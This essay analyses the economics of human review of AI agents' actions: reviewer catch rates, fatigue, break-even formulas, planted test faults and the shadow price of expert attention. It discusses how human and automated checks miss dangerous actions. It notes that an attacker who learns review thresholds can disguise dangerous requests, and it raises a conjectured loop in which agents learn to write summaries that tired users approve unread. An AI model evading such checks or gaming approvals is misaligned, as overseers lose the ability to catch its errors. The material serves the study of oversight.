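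The low-prevalence effect is more likely to carry over, because it also occurs in self-paced inspection by trained radiologists and airport screeners. But a dangerous change to a billing system may look like nothing the reviewer has seen, whereas a baggage screener knows what a gun looks like. Finding such a change takes understanding as well as attention, and nobody has shown that rarity impairs understanding as much as attention.

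Experiments on AI oversight have found both declines and improvements in reviewers' performance. Anthropic's testers caught less after many prompts, while Dissanayake and colleagues' participants improved, fixing 28 percent of hidden defects in the first three tasks and 51 percent in the next three. Those participants reviewed whole functions, saw their results halfway through and had only six tasks. Anthropic's testers clicked through dozens of short prompts and, as far as the post reports, received no feedback on their mistakes.

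The clinicians in Ancker and colleagues' study fit this contrast, since they responded less when they received more alerts per visit but not when they saw more patients. These studies suggest that a long series of trivial requests is more likely to cause inattention than a long day of substantial ones. This remains a conjecture until someone varies the number of prompts and the length of the session independently.

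A recent failure may also restore attention only briefly. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These samples are small, so the pattern may not hold.

### Agent design and the loss of skill

Mitchell and colleagues place much of the blame on how companies build and deploy agents. In their account, an agent presents its work in a form that suits its own processing, faster than anyone can follow, and one person is expected to use the work, judge it and foresee the consequences. They also suspect a feedback loop. If developers train agents on user approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write summaries that are easy to approve. In this position paper, the loop is only a possibility that nobody has yet demonstrated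 in deployed agents.

The longer people leave work to a machine, the less they practice the skills they need to judge it. Reviewers may therefore get worse at oversight the longer they do it, and rest doesn't restore lost skill the way it relieves tiredness. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this loss of skill an irony of automation in 1983, because the operator has to take over in the hardest cases.

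Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported possible evidence of this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four centers in Poland had introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths during the examination. The researchers studied 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, comparing those from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

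The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the machine to point things out, and that habit could fade faster than a lost skill returns. Either would be a problem for an approval gate, because the reviewer is there to catch errors that the AI misses.

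Skilled reviewers seem to catch more of an agent's errors. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17 percent of hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference. A company that replaces its billing specialists with people who have only ever approved the AI's changes could therefore catch fewer errors, even if the new reviewers are just as attentive.

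Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for users to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorize actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt, and the improvement between Dissanayake and colleagues' two rounds suggests that feedback can help.

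### What the remedies cost in reviewing time

Mitchell and colleagues recommend measures including planted errors, breaks, regular work without AI, and having reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's. All of these take up reviewers' time, 75 percent of which is already filled in the billing case.

Suppose one of the day's 60 changes is faulty. Planting six more faults a day would raise the share of faulty changes from under 2 percent to about 11. Reviewing them would take 36 minutes a day, raise the reviewer's utilization to 82.5 percent, and increase the average wait from 18 minutes to about 28. The company would have about 120 planted faults a month, enough to estimate an 80 percent catch rate to within about 7 percentage points. The software would have to keep each planted fault from going live, even if the reviewer approved it.

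It's uncertain whether planting faults would also improve the reviewer's attention. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job.

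The reviewer has two free hours a day, so she could rest whenever no reviews are waiting, with almost no effect on waits. A ten-minute break every hour would take 80 minutes a day and push utilization to 90 percent, where waits become very long. To keep up her skill, she could prepare one change a week by hand, which takes an hour, as long as ten reviews.

Recording her own view first could easily become the remedy that takes the most time. If working out the right tax rate before seeing the AI's proposal added 2 minutes to every review, reviews would fill her whole day and the queue would grow without limit. Doing this for a random tenth of the changes would take 12 minutes a day and let the company compare her catch rate on those changes with her catch rate on the rest.

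## What a review is worth when reviewers miss errors

Suppose two companies both run the billing case. Each has a reviewer who spends 6 minutes on each of 60 changes a day, one of which is faulty. Review costs each company $540 a day, and their logs look much the same. The first reviewer stops 80 percent of the faulty changes and the second stops 20 percent. Over 100 working days, each company spends $54,000 on review, which prevents 80 errors at the first company and 20 at the second.

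The usual test for whether review is worthwhile compares its cost with the error rate multiplied by the cost of an uncaught error. Kovrr, a company that sells estimates of AI risk, argues in its post *Oversight ROI Depends on a Rate Nobody Measures* (2026) that this test overstates the value of oversight because it leaves out the share of errors that reviewers catch. An error that a reviewer approves still has its full cost, plus the cost of the review.

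### The break-even condition

A review pays for itself when the loss it prevents exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time, the delay and the good work she wrongly rejects:

*bcL* > *P* + *D* + (1 − *b*)*fK*

On the left, *b* is the share of items that are faulty, *c* is the catch rate, and *L* is the loss avoided by stopping a fault, minus the cost of fixing it. On the right, *P* is the cost of the reviewer's time per item and *D* is the cost of the delay. She rejects a share *f* of the good items, and each wrong rejection costs *K*.

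In the billing case, *P* is $9. The average change waits 18 minutes and spends 6 in review, so *D* is $8. Suppose the reviewer also rejects 2 percent of the good changes, and someone then spends an hour, costing $90, making each one by hand. This adds $1.77 per change and brings the total to $18.77. If one change in 60 is faulty, the gate pays for itself when stopping a fault saves more than about $1,400 if reviewers catch 80 percent of faults, or more than about $5,600 if they catch 20 percent.

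Some published formulas assume that the reviewer never errs. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decisions*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) include the reviewer's errors in the cost of sending a case for review, but leave them out when they calculate the highest price at which a review is worth buying. At a gate where reviewers catch 13.6 percent of faults, a review prevents only 13.6 percent of the loss that a perfect review would prevent.

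*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) uses the share of items still wrong after review in its evaluation. If reviewers leave 1 percent of items wrong, partly through their own mistakes, review can't be worth its cost for a system that already gets more than 99 percent right.

A reviewer who is less accurate than the model can still add value when some mistakes are much more expensive than others, although Kovrr says that oversight adds value only if the reviewer is more accurate. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and a reviewer stops half of the dangerous commands and 2 percent of the harmless ones. She is wrong about 2 percent of the time, whereas approving everything would be wrong only 0.1 percent of the time. But if a dangerous command costs $100,000 and a needless stop costs $5, she prevents an expected $50,000 of losses per 1,000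 commands and causes about $100 of needless stops.

### The cost of each fault caught

A company that can't estimate *L* can still calculate what it pays for each fault its reviewers stop:

cost per fault caught = *P*/(*bc*)

Suppose a developer takes 10 seconds to review a permission prompt. At $90 an hour, this costs 25 cents. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the cost per catch depends on the catch rate as follows:

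| Catch rate | Prompts reviewed per catch | Cost per catch |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (a perfect reviewer) | 1,000 | $250 |
| 17% (testers early in a session) | 5,900 | $1,470 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 7,400 | $1,840 |
| 5% (testers after 50 or more prompts) | 20,000 | $5,000 |

Only the three lower catch rates were measured, in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. The 10 seconds, the wage and the fault rate are assumptions. The fault rate is probably the least certain of these. If one command in 10,000 were dangerous, every cost in the table would be ten times as high. The fault rate is also hard to measure. A company would need about 3,000 independent commands with no dangerous ones to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, according to the formula in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation*.

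The catch rate may also be very different elsewhere. Players caught about two thirds of the threats in 40,000 plays of a browser game, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. At that rate, a catch would cost $375. But people playing a game about spotting threats presumably expect to find some, so their catch rate is a poor guide to that of developers at work. Companies rarely have such figures for their own systems. *The Checking Problem* (2026) says that in regulated firms, every AI pilot reports accuracy but almost none report how detectable the errors are.

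Delay and wrong rejections can easily cost more than the time reviewers spend reading. If each prompt delays an agent by 5 minutes and the agent's time is worth $20 an hour, the delay costs $1.67 per prompt. At a 13.6 percent catch rate, that raises the cost per catch from $1,840 to about $14,100. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that even a low false-alarm rate can swamp reviewers when nearly all actions are harmless. A reviewer who stops 1 percent of harmless commands and 13.6 percent of dangerous ones would stop about 73 harmless commands for each dangerous one.

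The cost also depends on what other safeguards already catch. Of the 116 dangerous commands that Anthropic's automated check allowed, the testers stopped 6. If the check is running anyway, each additional dangerous command that a person stops costs about $44,000 under the same assumptions.

A low cost per catch can be a sign of poor review. Suppose tired reviewers spend 2 seconds on each prompt and catch 5 percent of dangerous commands, while careful reviewers spend 10 seconds and catch 17 percent. Each catch costs $1,000 with the tired reviewers and $1,470 with the careful ones, but the tired reviewers miss more. The company should instead consider the cost of each additional catch, which is about $1,670, because the extra 8 seconds cost 20 cents per prompt and raise the catch rate by 12 percentage points. Careful reading is worthwhile if a dangerous command costs more than that.

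### How long to spend on each review

Lijo uses search theory to work out how long a check should last. In his model, the chance of finding a fault within *t* minutes is 1 − *e*^(−*t*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time it takes to find a fault that is there. Each minute finds fewer faults than the one before, so the reviewer should stop when another minute would cost more than it is likely to save. If *w* is her wage per minute, that happens at:

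*t* = *κ* ln(*bL*/(*κw*))

Suppose a reviewer takes 5 minutes on average to find a fault in a billing change, one change in 60 is faulty, and stopping a fault saves $900. The best review then lasts about 3.5 minutes and catches half the faults. Extending it to 6 minutes would catch 70 percent, but each additional fault caught would cost about $1,130, more than the $900 it saves. The average cost over the full 6 minutes would be about $770 per fault caught, which is below $900 even though the last 2.5 minutes lose money.

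In this model, if the AI makes twice as many faults, the best review lasts 6.9 minutes instead of 3.5, and 0.83 percent of changes still go live with a fault. A more accurate AI saves reviewing time but does not reduce the share of changes that go live with a fault until its fault rate falls below 0.83 percent, at which point review is no longer worthwhile. Making faults easier to find does reduce that share. These results assume that the reviewer knows how often the AI errs.

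Lijo tested what happens when this belief is wrong, using an AI model as the reviewer. When he told it that errors were a tenth as common in the drafts as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment did not test human reviewers, but they also have to guess how often the AI errs.

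### When reviewers tire

A reviewer's catch rate may also fall as she reviews more items, in which case extra review capacity could do harm. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that if the reviewer's accuracy is fixed and cases are chosen optimally, more capacity never raises the total cost, though each additional review helps less.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop the assumption that a person's accuracy is fixed. Their image-classification system, FALCON, decides whether the AI or a person should classify each image, based on the image and how many the person has already handled in the session. It learns by trial and error to maximize correct answers while keeping the person's share of the work within set limits. Because each image sent to the person makes them less accurate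 later, FALCON can save them for the images where they help most.

These tests used simulated people, whose accuracy rises briefly as they warm up, then falls along an S-shaped curve to a minimum. On one collection of images, FALCON's accuracy averaged 72.4 percent across different divisions of work when people tired quickly, compared with 67.4 percent for the best rival method. When people barely tired, FALCON led by less than a percentage point, and dividing the work had no advantage over leaving it all to the person or the AI.

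Zhang and colleagues took one fatigue curve from real radiologists, whose detection rate fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 mammograms, but applied it to simulated people looking at other images. These simulated people never recover within a session, and every case tires them equally. They also answer in place of the AI, whereas a reviewer at an approval gate judges a proposal the AI has already made.

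*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates something closer to an approval gate. Fixed rules and an AI model score 125 coding-agent actions for risk, and those above a threshold go to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action in its first *C* reviews. Its catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20 percent. When more actions are sent to the reviewer, fewer dangerous ones skip review, but it misses more of those it sees.

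| Reviews before she tires (*C*) | Share of actions sent to her at the best setting | Dangerous actions missed at the best setting | Dangerous actions missed if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumes the fatigue curve and presents this as a consequence of the model rather than a finding about people. If the reviewer never tired, sending her every action would stop all the dangerous ones.

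The best review shares of 64 to 72 percent don't transfer to ordinary work either. Turan deliberately chose hard cases and labeled 83 of the 125 actions, or 66 percent, as needing approval or blocking, so even a perfect filter would have sent the reviewer about two thirds of them. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the best share could be far smaller. The labels are also one person's judgment. When Turan had an AI model play three kinds of reviewer, the cautious one called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe, so a catch rate depends partly on who decides what is dangerous.

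### Can more review make a system less safe?

Turan's conclusion requires the catch rate to fall as reviews accumulate. Together, the experiments by Anthropic and by Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that this is more likely for short, repetitive prompts than for substantial reviews. *Habituation at the Gate* reports field data in which reviewers requested changes in 11.2 percent of their earlier reviews and 5.6 percent of their later ones. The drop could mean that they paid less attention or that the agents' code improved.

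For a filter to improve safety, the decline in the reviewer's catch rate must also lose more catches than the extra reviews add. Suppose a session has 200 prompts, and a developer catches 17 percent of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts she reads and 5 percent after that. If dangerous commands are spread evenly and she reads every prompt, she stops 8 percent of them. If a filter sends her only 50 prompts, she stops 17 percent of the dangerous commands among those 50. The filter therefore improves safety only if those 50 prompts contain more than 47 percent of the session's dangerous commands. A random selection would contain 25 percent and make the system less safe.

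Reviewing fewer actions therefore helps only if the system can identify which ones to leave out. Some systems are much better at this than others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed a person to review 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a finding that sending people only selected cases improved detection by about 15 percent over sending them every case, at the same false-alarm rate.

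More prompts can also reduce safety even if they don't tire anyone, because users may turn them off. In 80 of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users had let actions run without approval. Some did so to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often turning off prompts leads to harm.

The claim that more review can make a system less safe is therefore plausible for long series of trivial prompts when a good filter is available, but it gives little reason to cut back on reviews of whole billing changes.

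### Ways to keep the catch rate up

A company can also divide the reviewing among more people. If two developers each take 50 of 100 prompts, and both catch 17 percent, the cost per catch is $1,470. One developer who reads all 100 catches 11 percent on average, at about $2,270 per catch. Splitting the prompts adds no reading time, though it interrupts a second person's other work. Rotation has the same effect in Turan's model, where five reviewers who each take 25 actions would miss nothing if each could handle 25 before tiring. Real reviewers would do much worse, since even Anthropic's early group missed 83 percent.

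Having two people review the same prompt doubles the labor. If each catches 13.6 percent and their misses are independent, together they catch 25 percent, at about $1,970 per catch. In practice, reviewers tend to miss some of the same things. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions of information. Human reviewers may likewise all overlook a missing discount rule, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

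Planting test items shows whether any of this works. Reviewing 1,000 planted commands at 10 seconds each costs $250 and would measure a catch rate of around 14 percent to within about 2 percentage points. At one planted command per 1,000 prompts, the test would take a million prompts, but planting them more often may make reviewers more alert than usual. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws throughout the agents' activity and counting those that both the automated monitors and the human reviewers miss. The count would include flaws that never reach a person.

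Another option is to ask reviewers fewer, larger questions, such as whether to approve a plan. The 22 permission prompts in the earlier coding task cost $5.50 to review at 10 seconds each, and the same money would pay for 3 minutes and 40 seconds of reviewing a plan. At the testers' overall catch rate, the plan review would be the better use of the money if it prevented more than 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands. That may be easy to achieve, but nobody seems to have measured it.

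### Deterrence and responsibility

A gate may also prevent faults before they reach the reviewer. Staff may write their instructions more carefully if they know someone will check the result, which would lower the fault rate measured at the gate. Suppose a gate reduces the fault rate from three in 1,000 to two, and the reviewer catches 5 percent of the remaining faults. Per 1,000 items, the extra care prevents one fault and the reviewer stops 0.1, so a company that counts only catches would miss most of the benefit. A gate could also raise the fault rate if people become careless because they expect the reviewer to find their mistakes. To measure the effect, a company could use the same audit to compare fault rates in teams with and without a gate.

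An approval can also weaken later checks. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in the US food-assistance program SNAP. Cases that the AI flags get no ordinary review afterward, so any error the reviewer fails to correct remains. When reviewers corrected 60 percent of flagged errors instead of all of them, 24 jurisdictions reached the target instead of 27, even though unflagged cases still got ordinary review.

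Gates also establish who is responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes recording each approval against a named person, so that someone has to answer for careless approvals. The record can help a customer who wants compensation or an auditor who wants to know who decided. It can also put the blame on a reviewer who had 10 seconds to judge a command she couldn't have understood.

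## Scarce expert attention and its shadow price

In 1971, the economist Herbert Simon remarked that information consumes its recipients' attention, so plentiful information makes attention scarce. An AI that prepares 60 billing changes a day consumes the reviewer's attention in the same way. The break-even condition uses her wage, $1.50 a minute, as the cost of her time, but each minute she spends on a review can cost the company much more or much less than that.

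When a reviewer spends a minute on an approval, her employer loses the value of what she would otherwise have done. This opportunity cost is zero if she would have sat idle, and may be far more than her wage if she would have settled a dispute with a large customer. The shadow price applies the same idea to a limited resource. It is the value of having one more unit, here one more minute of a reviewer's attention.

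### The value of one more hour

Suppose a tax specialist could do three kinds of work each week. Four hours of contract disputes would save the company $600 an hour, three hours of checking discount rules would save $200 an hour, and five hours of checking routine tax rates would save $40 an hour. If she does the most valuable work first, the value of an extra hour depends on how many hours she already has:

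| Hours available per week | Use of one more hour | Shadow price of an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | contract disputes | $600 |
| 6 | discount rules | $200 |
| 10 | routine tax rates | $40 |
| 14 | none, since all the work takes 12 hours | $0 |

If her wage is $90 an hour, it understates the cost of her time in the first two rows and overstates it in the last two.

In general, let *x*ᵢ be the hours spent on work of kind *i*, *v*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) the value of that work, and *H* the total hours available. The company wants the greatest total value for which the hours add up to no more than *H*. The standard method is to charge an amount *μ* for each hour and maximize

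*v*₁(*x*₁) + … + *v*ₙ(*x*ₙ) − *μ*(*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ − *H*)

Economists call *μ* the Lagrange multiplier on the limit. If the limit binds, *μ* is the charge at which the planned hours equal the limit. Each kind of work then gets time until its next hour is worth only *μ*. If the next hour of one kind were worth more, the company could gain by moving an hour to it from another. An additional hour is therefore worth *μ* wherever the specialist spends it, which makes *μ* the shadow price. If all the worthwhile work fits with hours to spare, another hour adds nothing and *μ* is zero.

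### Experts who handle only exceptions

Companies have long kept routine work away from people whose attention is expensive. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, wrote in 1924 that he worked fairly hard, "but on exceptions." The economist Luis Garicano modeled this practice in 2000, and *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) extends his model to AI.

In the model, each worker tackles one problem per period and solves it if she knows enough. Otherwise she can ask an expert, who spends time on the question whether or not he knows the answer. Let *z* be the share of problems that workers solve alone and *q* the time a question takes, as a fraction of a period. One expert can then support this many workers:

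*n* = 1/(*q*(1 − *z*))

Suppose a problem takes a worker an hour and a question takes the expert 6 minutes, so *q* is 0.1. If workers solve 80 percent of problems alone, one expert can support 50 workers. If they solve 90 percent, he can support 100. A gate that sends him every problem would reduce the number to 10, however many the workers could have solved alone.

The model makes selective review look easier than it is, because workers in it know when they can't solve a problem. An AI may use the wrong tax rate without flagging the error. *The Turing Valley* (2024) also treats knowledge as having many dimensions, so a person and a machine can each solve problems that the other can't. A company that sends an expert only the problems that are hard for the AI may therefore miss errors the expert would have noticed immediately.

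Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is plentiful and human time is scarce. They compare autonomous AI, which can do the work itself, with AI that can only advise people. When AI can only advise, some computing power has no use, so its price falls to zero, as in the last row of the specialist's table. An expert who can solve every problem and leads a team of autonomous AI agents earns 1/*q*, the value of all the answers he has time to give. With 6-minute questions, that is ten times what he could produce alone.

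In this model, the wage equals the shadow price because firms compete for experts, everyone's knowledge is visible, and people change roles without delay. In practice, an expert's wage stays the same from a quiet morning to a busy afternoon, even though the value of the expert's next minute changes.

Total output in the model is higher with autonomous AI than with restricted AI, but the difference doesn't measure the cost of an approval gate, because the restricted AI gives advice, whereas an AI behind a gate does the work and waits for permission. The model also assumes that an unsolved problem produces nothing, while a wrong billing change can do damage.

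### What one more change costs the others

The billing reviewer has two free hours a day, so her time would have a shadow price of zero if her daily hours were the only constraint. But changes arrive at random, so an additional change still lengthens the wait for others.

With exponentially distributed review times, whose squared variation is 1, the Pollaczek-Khinchine formula gives an average wait of

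*W* = *λτ*²/(1 − *λτ*)

where *λ* is again the hourly arrival rate and *τ* the average review time in hours. Raising *λ* slightly increases the average wait at the rate d*W*/d*λ*, which is *τ*²/(1 − *λτ*)². Since *λ* changes an hour bear this increase, each additional change makes the others wait a total of

*λτ*²/(1 − *λτ*)²

With 7.5 changes an hour and reviews of 0.1 hours, an additional change delays the others by a total of 0.075/0.0625, or 1.2 hours. At $20 per change-hour, that delay costs $24. At 72 changes a day, the delay rises to 9 hours and the cost to $180.

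| Changes per day | Extra waiting for other changes | Cost of that waiting | Cost per minute of review | Reviewer's wage per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 minutes | $4 | $0.67 | $1.50 |
| 60 | 1.2 hours | $24 | $4 | $1.50 |
| 72 | 9 hours | $180 | $30 | $1.50 |

The cost per minute also applies when she spends longer on a change already in the queue. At 60 changes a day, she leaves an average of three others waiting when she finishes one. An extra minute delays those three and every change that arrives before she next clears the queue, 12 changes in all. At 72 changes a day, an extra minute delays 90 changes.

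Ninety changes are more than a day's work, so part of the $180 falls on later days. The price is lower if she stays late each evening to clear the list. It is also lower if she takes urgent changes first, because an extra routine change then delays mostly other routine changes, which cost little to delay. These figures also scale with the assumed cost of delay. At $1 per change-hour and 60 changes a day, a minute of review adds only 20 cents in delay to the other changes, much less than her wage for that minute.

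Whether to add the reviewer's wage to the congestion cost depends on what she does when no changes are waiting. At 60 changes a day, a minute of review costs the company $5.50 if she does other work worth $90 an hour, and $4 if she has nothing else to do.

These prices apply only to small changes in her workload. Multiplying $4 by the 360 minutes she spends reviewing would give $1,440 a day, four times the actual cost of waiting, because the first few minutes of review on an otherwise empty day delay almost nothing.

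The shadow price matters most for small additions to her work. Reviewing six planted test faults a day would cost $54 at her wage, but it would also make the 60 real changes wait longer, which would cost roughly $206.

### When a draft is worth checking

A reviewer can use the price of attention to decide which drafts to check. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that she glances at a draft and estimates the risk that it contains an error from clues such as vague citations or missing calculations. Let *π* be that risk, *L* the loss if the error escapes, *θ* the cost of a unit of her attention, and *g* the effectiveness of review, meaning the rate at which it removes the remaining risk. Reviewing for a time *r* then has an expected cost of

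*θr* + *πLe*^(−*gr*)

At the start of a review, each unit of time reduces the expected loss by *gπL*. She should therefore review the draft only if this exceeds *θ*, that is, if

*π* > *θ*/(*gL*)

Above this threshold, she should spend longer on riskier drafts. This rule matches Lijo's stopping rule for review time, with the shadow price of attention in place of the wage.

Bartolucci and Vivo derive that cost from the queue. Longer reviews make other tasks wait, which makes attention more expensive and raises the threshold. Their example compares two workloads that differ only in how common risky drafts are:

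| | Mostly medium-risk drafts | More high-risk drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of attention | 0.43 | 1.32 |
| Risk above which she reviews a draft | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Time spent on a draft with a 25% risk | 26 minutes | none |
| Time spent on a draft with a 50% risk | 46 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Average wait | 45 minutes | 1 hour 46 minutes |

When risky drafts become more common, the reviewer checks each of them less and stops checking moderately risky ones altogether. In this model, she does so because it is the best use of her limited time by the rule's measure, not because she is tired or careless. Bartolucci and Vivo note that risk and workload often rise together, for instance at the end of a quarter, so scrutiny may fall just when it would prevent the most errors.

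The example may overstate how much the threshold rises because it keeps the loss from an escaped error fixed. If the same team has to repair the error, the repair also becomes more expensive when attention is scarce. Suppose the assumed loss covers only other harm, and the company adds the average repair time, 1.5 hours in the example, priced at the cost of attention. With the attention costs in the table, the threshold would then rise only from 0.08 to 0.17. The congested reviewer would still check less, but avoiding rework would give her more reason to check.

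The price of attention must also be consistent with the length of reviews. Suppose again that finding a fault in a billing change takes 5 minutes on average and stopping it saves $900. At $4 a minute, the threshold is 2.2 percent, higher than the one-in-60 chance that a typical change is faulty. Under the rule, the reviewer would therefore approve typical changes unread, but then the queue would disappear and her time would become cheap again.

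If review times vary in the same way and she has no other work, the two settle at about 4.4 minutes per review and about $1.24 per minute of attention, including the delay to the change under review. At 72 changes a day, the best review lasts 3.8 minutes, and her catch rate falls from 59 to 54 percent. This response is much smaller than the original prices would lead one to expect, because shorter reviews also reduce congestion.

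With a fixed threshold, an attacker who learns which requests get no review can make dangerous ones look just safe enough to avoid it. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest choosing what to check partly at random.

### Fixed caseloads for each expert

Other systems limit the number of cases each expert can take instead of putting a price on attention. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents one such system, DeCCaF, for detecting bank fraud. It estimates how likely the software and each analyst are to judge a case correctly. It then assigns a whole batch of cases at once to minimize the expected cost of errors while keeping each analyst within their limit.

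Assigning the batch together matters because the best expert's time may be worth more on a case where the others would do badly. Suppose Ana has time for one of two cases and her colleague Ben will take the other. Ana would be right 95 percent of the time on the first case and 90 percent on the second, while Ben would be right 90 percent of the time on the first and 50 percent on the second. If Ana takes the first case because she is more accurate on it, the two get 1.45 decisions right on average. If she takes the second, they get 1.8 right.

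The example also gives a shadow price. If Ana could take both cases, the average would rise to 1.85. If an error costs $1,000, one more place on her caseload is worth $50. This value depends on both her skill and how well Ben can do the case she gives up.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank-account applications with nine simulated analysts. DeCCaF cut the cost of errors by 8.4 percent on average. In five of six scenarios, it clearly beat the main alternative, which assigns cases one at a time to the best analyst who still has room. In the sixth, it did no better than random assignment.

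The DeCCaF tests required each analyst to take a set number of cases, so none could be left idle. Under this rule, a place on an analyst's caseload can have a negative shadow price, because the analyst may have to take a case that the software would judge better. Alves and colleagues note that the rule could set a maximum instead. Turan points out that DeCCaF also holds each expert's error rate fixed, so it can't account for reviewers who tire.

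Fixed caseloads suit a company that knows each morning which experts will be at work. Alves and colleagues argue that a constant charge per case would work badly when experts' availability varies, because it would be too low on some days and too high on others. But a caseload limit doesn't show what another hour of expert time would be worth. To find out, the company has to rerun the assignment with a higher limit.

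In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) let the shadow price of review vary with the queue. Their system sends a social-media post to a human reviewer only if the loss that review would avoid exceeds the estimated delay it would cause, based on how many similar posts are already waiting. In simulations, this worked substantially better than rules that ignored congestion. But they assume that reviewers always judge correctly, so the system could send reviewers posts on which their opinion adds little.

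### Hiring, measurement and learning

If an expert's time stays expensive, the company can employ more experts, so in the long run the shadow price should tend towards the wage plus the cost of training. Suppose training a billing specialist costs $40,000 and she then works 3,200 hours before leaving. Training adds $12.50 an hour to her $90 wage, so the long-run shadow price would be about $102.50 an hour, compared with $240 now because of congestion.

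However, a price of $240 doesn't justify hiring a full-time second reviewer today. As the queue calculation showed, she would cost more than she saves, because the first hour or so of help removes most of the queue.

New experts may also be slow to train, and AI could affect how many there are. In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI that can do only the work of less knowledgeable people pushes some of them into solving exceptions, which increases the supply of experts but adds ones who know less than those before them. In practice, juniors often learn by doing the routine work that AI takes over. Bartolucci and Vivo expect AI to replace routine drafting more easily than expert judgment, which would reduce junior work and increase demand for senior review. A shortage of experts could then last for years, with the shadow price of their time well above their wage.

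A company can't observe a shadow price directly, and any error in its estimate of the cost of delay changes the estimated price in proportion. But it can still see when the price rises and falls. In the billing case, a minute of the reviewer's time costs about $1.33 for each change waiting behind the one she is reviewing, which comes to about $12 when nine changes are waiting and almost nothing when none are. To check such estimates, the company could give her an extra hour of help on randomly chosen days and measure how much waiting and how many errors the help prevents.

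Some experts may also value reviewing because they learn from it. If an hour of review makes a new specialist's later work $30 more valuable, the company should subtract $30 from the price of that hour. The benefit is probably largest for unfamiliar changes and close to zero for routine tax rates like those the specialist has already reviewed many times.

AI can learn from reviews too. Lykouris and Weng's system sends some posts to human reviewers mainly to improve its later decisions, but allows only one such post in the queue at a time. A billing department could similarly set aside a few reviews a day for training people or the AI, preferably when the queue is short.

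## Oversight costs that fall on users and outsiders

The company in the billing case pays its reviewer $540 a day. If it instead asked customers to approve the changes to their own accounts, and each customer took 6 minutes, people would still spend six hours a day on review, but the company would pay for none of it. Its books would show no cost for review, and it would have little financial reason to ask for fewer approvals.

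Economists call a cost that falls on someone outside a decision an externality. The work of checking AI output can fall on customers, colleagues or complete outsiders:

| Who does the checking | Who pays | Who benefits | Did the payer agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer who confirms each step | the customer, in time | the customer, who avoids mistakes, and the company, which saves on checking | partly, by using the product |
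| A colleague who receives unchecked AI output | the colleague, and the employer through her wages | the sender, who finishes sooner | usually not |
| An open-source maintainer who receives AI-written reports or code | the maintainer, often in unpaid time | the sender, and the software's users if the work is good | to contributions in general, but not to this volume |

### The customer who confirms each step

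Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers, companies and users should share the work of oversight, but that it now falls almost entirely on users. Guidelines and interface messages tell people to "review" or "double-check" AI output, but the tools for doing so are mostly missing. Contracts can also assign this work to users. In its December 2024 terms of use, OpenAI told users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it.

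In Claude Code, the burden of oversight moved from users' attention to their bills, and then to Anthropic. Anthropic says that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from permission prompts, which place the burden of review on users. The automated check that replaced most prompts uses some extra computing for each tool call. Anthropic at first charged users for this computing, then stopped doing so on individual and team plans in August 2026. Subscribers may still pay for it through the price of their plan, but Anthropic now has a direct reason to make each check cheaper.

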